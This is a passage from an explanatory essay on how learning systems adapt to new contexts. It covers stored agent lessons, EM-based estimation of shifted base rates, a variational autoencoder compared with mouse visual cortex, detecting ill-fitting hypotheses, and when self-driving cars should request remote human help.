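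These scores alone do not show whether the system learned anything. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the tasks and pass 46% of all assignments, close to the best system's scores. The system may still have learned, since the assignments get harder and a constant pass rate could hide an improvement. Giving the same assignments to a copy without stored memories would help settle the question.

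Developers already use stored lessons in products. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that extracts short lessons from an agent's past attempts and merges them into guidelines. Using all 191 guidelines raised DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate on a standard test by 9.5 percentage points. The best number of guidelines depended on the model, so developers can't use the same number for every agent. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that experience stored by one model also helped others, which would let a company keep that experience when it replaces a model. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) states that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

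### Estimating a new base rate without labels

The agents in these tests usually receive feedback on how well they did. A car that passes a dim shape at the roadside may never receive feedback on whether it was a pedestrian. It can still estimate how common pedestrians are, using a method that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) described in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*.

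The method builds on the correction for a known base rate, which replaces the old prior odds with the new ones. When the new rate is unknown, the program starts with an estimate, corrects every output to fit it, and uses the average of the corrected outputs as the next estimate. It repeats this until the estimate stops changing. This is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general statistical method for problems with missing information.

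Suppose a network was trained on images, half of which contained a pedestrian, and now receives 1,000 unlabelled images from a new district. The program starts with the training rate of 50%, so its first correction leaves the outputs unchanged, and they average 34%. This average is too high if pedestrians are rarer in the new district, because each output still reflects a 50% base rate. The program therefore multiplies each image's odds by 34/66 and averages the resulting probabilities, which gives 26%. In the next round, it multiplies the original odds by 26/74.

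| Number of images | Network's output | Corrected for a base rate of 34% | Corrected for a base rate of 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 82% | 76% |
| 200 | 40% | 26% | 19% |
| 200 | 20% | 11% | 8% |
| 400 | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Average | 34% | 26% | 22% |

Further rounds bring the estimate down to about 18%, where it stays. At that point, the base rate used for the correction equals the average of the corrected outputs.

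Saerens and colleagues tested the method on three sets of medical data. They trained networks on equal numbers of patients from two classes, then tested them on sets in which one class made up only 20%. For diabetes, the method estimated the rate at 24.8% and raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% that the true rate would have given. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders, but only from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer, where there was less room for improvement. The researchers created the 20% rate by leaving out patients, so only the rate changed, whereas other things usually change too in a new hospital or city.

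The method can give a wrong estimate when the network is overconfident. Suppose the images scored 90% in the example should have been scored 80%, and those scored 10% should have been scored 20%. With the correct scores, the estimate would settle at about 4% instead of 18%. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, note that deep networks are often overconfident and that EM needs accurate probabilities for every class. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that even a common method of correcting confidence leaves a systematic error.

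Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative that needs only the most probable class to be right. It counts the cases the network classifies with high confidence, then uses that count to correct the less certain ones, one at a time. They report better estimates than EM gives on two standard collections of small images. But if pedestrians are so rare that "no pedestrian" is the most probable answer for every image, this method will count no pedestrians.

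A change in the images also causes errors, because the program cannot distinguish a dirty camera from a busier street. If dirt on the camera raises the score of the 400 clearest images from 10% to 40%, the estimate settles at about 34%, almost double what it was.

Saerens and colleagues also provide a test for whether the base rate has changed, because a needless correction can slightly reduce accuracy. In their experiment with artificial data, the test detected no change in any of ten runs at the training rate, and a change in every run at eight other rates. But the dirty camera could also produce a positive result, so a positive result is best treated as a reason to look at some of the images.

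A context-sensitive prior needs more than a single rate for the whole district. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) extends EM to base rates that depend on a known context, so a program could estimate separate rates for school streets and freeways. Each context may then have few cases. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, 2022) addresses a similar problem by adding imaginary earlier cases to the counts, much as the ideal coin predictor adds imaginary tosses.

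### Learning a new prior while keeping the old evidence

*TAVAE* (Meszéna, Murray and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole network, a task-amortised variational autoencoder, and compares the result with the brains of mice. A variational autoencoder learns to describe each image with a set of hidden features and to rebuild the image from them. It has a prior for how strongly each feature tends to appear and a likelihood for how the features produce an image.

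The researchers first trained an autoencoder with 1,799 hidden features on small patches of natural photographs. For a new task, they kept the likelihood and learned only a new prior. The program interprets the task's images with its current prior, sets the next prior from the average strength of each feature, and repeats. This alternation, also used to estimate base rates, settled after five rounds. To interpret an image in the new context, the network adjusts its old posterior for the new prior, as one would correct for a known base rate.

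The mice had learned to lick when they saw moving stripes at 45° and to refrain when the stripes were at 135°. Over six days of tests, the researchers changed the second angle to 90° on day two, then moved it closer to 45° each day. They recorded 15,027 nerve cells in ten mice, in the first area of the cortex to process images. Meszéna and colleagues compared the pattern of activity across these cells with the autoencoder's predictions under different priors, without fitting the autoencoder to the recordings.

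| Prior | Correlation with activity in trained mice | Correlation with the difference between trained and untrained mice |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 0.53 | Not applicable |
| Stripes at 45° and 135°, as in training | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Stripes at 45° and 90°, as on day two | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| A new prior for each day's stripes | 0.53 | −0.10 |

A prior that changed only on day two gave the best match. The mice's behaviour supports this. They licked by mistake less and less often during day two, but made more such mistakes from day three onwards. The recordings also changed gradually during day two, as expected if the new angle slowly replaced the old one in the prior.

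When the stripes matched neither learned angle, activity sometimes had two peaks. At 70°, cells that preferred angles on either side responded more than cells that preferred 70° itself. The autoencoder with the 45° and 90° prior showed the same pattern because its posterior was split between those two angles.

This is good evidence that a learned prior affects an early stage of vision, but it concerns one simple task, and the researchers selected the best prior from a few candidates. They do not claim that the brain uses their algorithm. For engineers, the more useful result is that a network can learn a new context from a few examples without retraining everything else. It should then sensibly use evidence it has not encountered in that context, as the transfer test requires. But the autoencoder needs a signal that a new task has begun, and the mice's failure to adapt after day two suggests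 that brains don't always detect a change either.

### Does any learned context fit?

A system can switch to the right prior only if it has learned one for the situation. If it hasn't, it should detect that none of its priors fit. Its confidence is a poor guide to whether they fit, because a posterior only compares the hypotheses the system already has.

Suppose a predictor knows only the earlier coins A and B, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time, and sees 52 heads in 100 tosses. If the two coins were equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of coin B are now 4⁵² to 4⁴⁸, or 256 to 1, so the predictor is 99.6% sure that the coin is B. But coin B should produce about 80 heads, with a standard deviation of 4. The result is seven standard deviations below that, and the coin is almost certainly neither A nor B. A driving system that knows only pedestrians and cyclists could be just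 as sure that a person on a scooter is a cyclist.

The remedy is to ask how well the best hypothesis fits, as well as how much better it fits than the others. This means checking whether a feature of the data, such as the number of heads, falls within its usual range under that hypothesis. Flagging improbable inputs would not work, because a run of 100 heads is about a trillion times as probable for coin B as any particular sequence with 80 heads and 20 tails, yet nobody who saw the run would believe that the coin was B. It is much harder to know which features to check in camera images.

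A posterior with two peaks, like that in the mice, might serve as a warning, but not a dependable one. The autoencoder with the original 45° and 135° prior showed only very weak double peaks for the same unfamiliar stripes.

Current language agents vary in how well they detect that their expectations are wrong. In logs of the text games, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max tested hypotheses about the hidden rules and revised them when the results did not fit. Weaker models sometimes repeated actions that had stopped working. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini kept choosing by position on the menu regardless of his reactions. These are individual examples, so they do not show how often each model detects a mismatch.

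### When to ask a person

A system that notices something unfamiliar can ask a remote worker for help. But if unfamiliar scenes are rare, even a fairly accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose 10 scenes in 100,000 are truly unfamiliar, and the detector catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the others. Remote workers would then receive about 1,009 requests, 9 of them real. Real problems would be about as rare among these requests as hazards were in Kosovicheva and colleagues' 1% session, where viewers missed more than half of the hazards and a warning did not help. Remote workers may have longer to look than those viewers did, but they could still get used to answering that all is well.

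Asking a remote worker also takes time, so whether a car should ask depends on the queue. Suppose the car has a 2% chance of being wrong about a junction, a mistake would do 1,000 units of harm, and asking would prevent 90% of mistakes. Asking then prevents 18 units of harm on average. If each second of waiting does one unit of harm, the car should ask when the answer takes 10 seconds but not when it takes 30.

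The requests are likely to come in clusters, because a single event can leave many cars needing help at once, as the power cut in San Francisco did. A company that hired only enough people to handle the usual rate of requests would then have cars waiting when a wrong guess was most dangerous.

Raising the threshold for requesting help would shorten the queue, but more cars would then act on expectations that no longer fit. Stopping until help arrives avoids that risk but blocks roads that ambulances may need. It would be better for the system to detect that the requests have a common cause and use one worker's answer to update the context for every car in the area.
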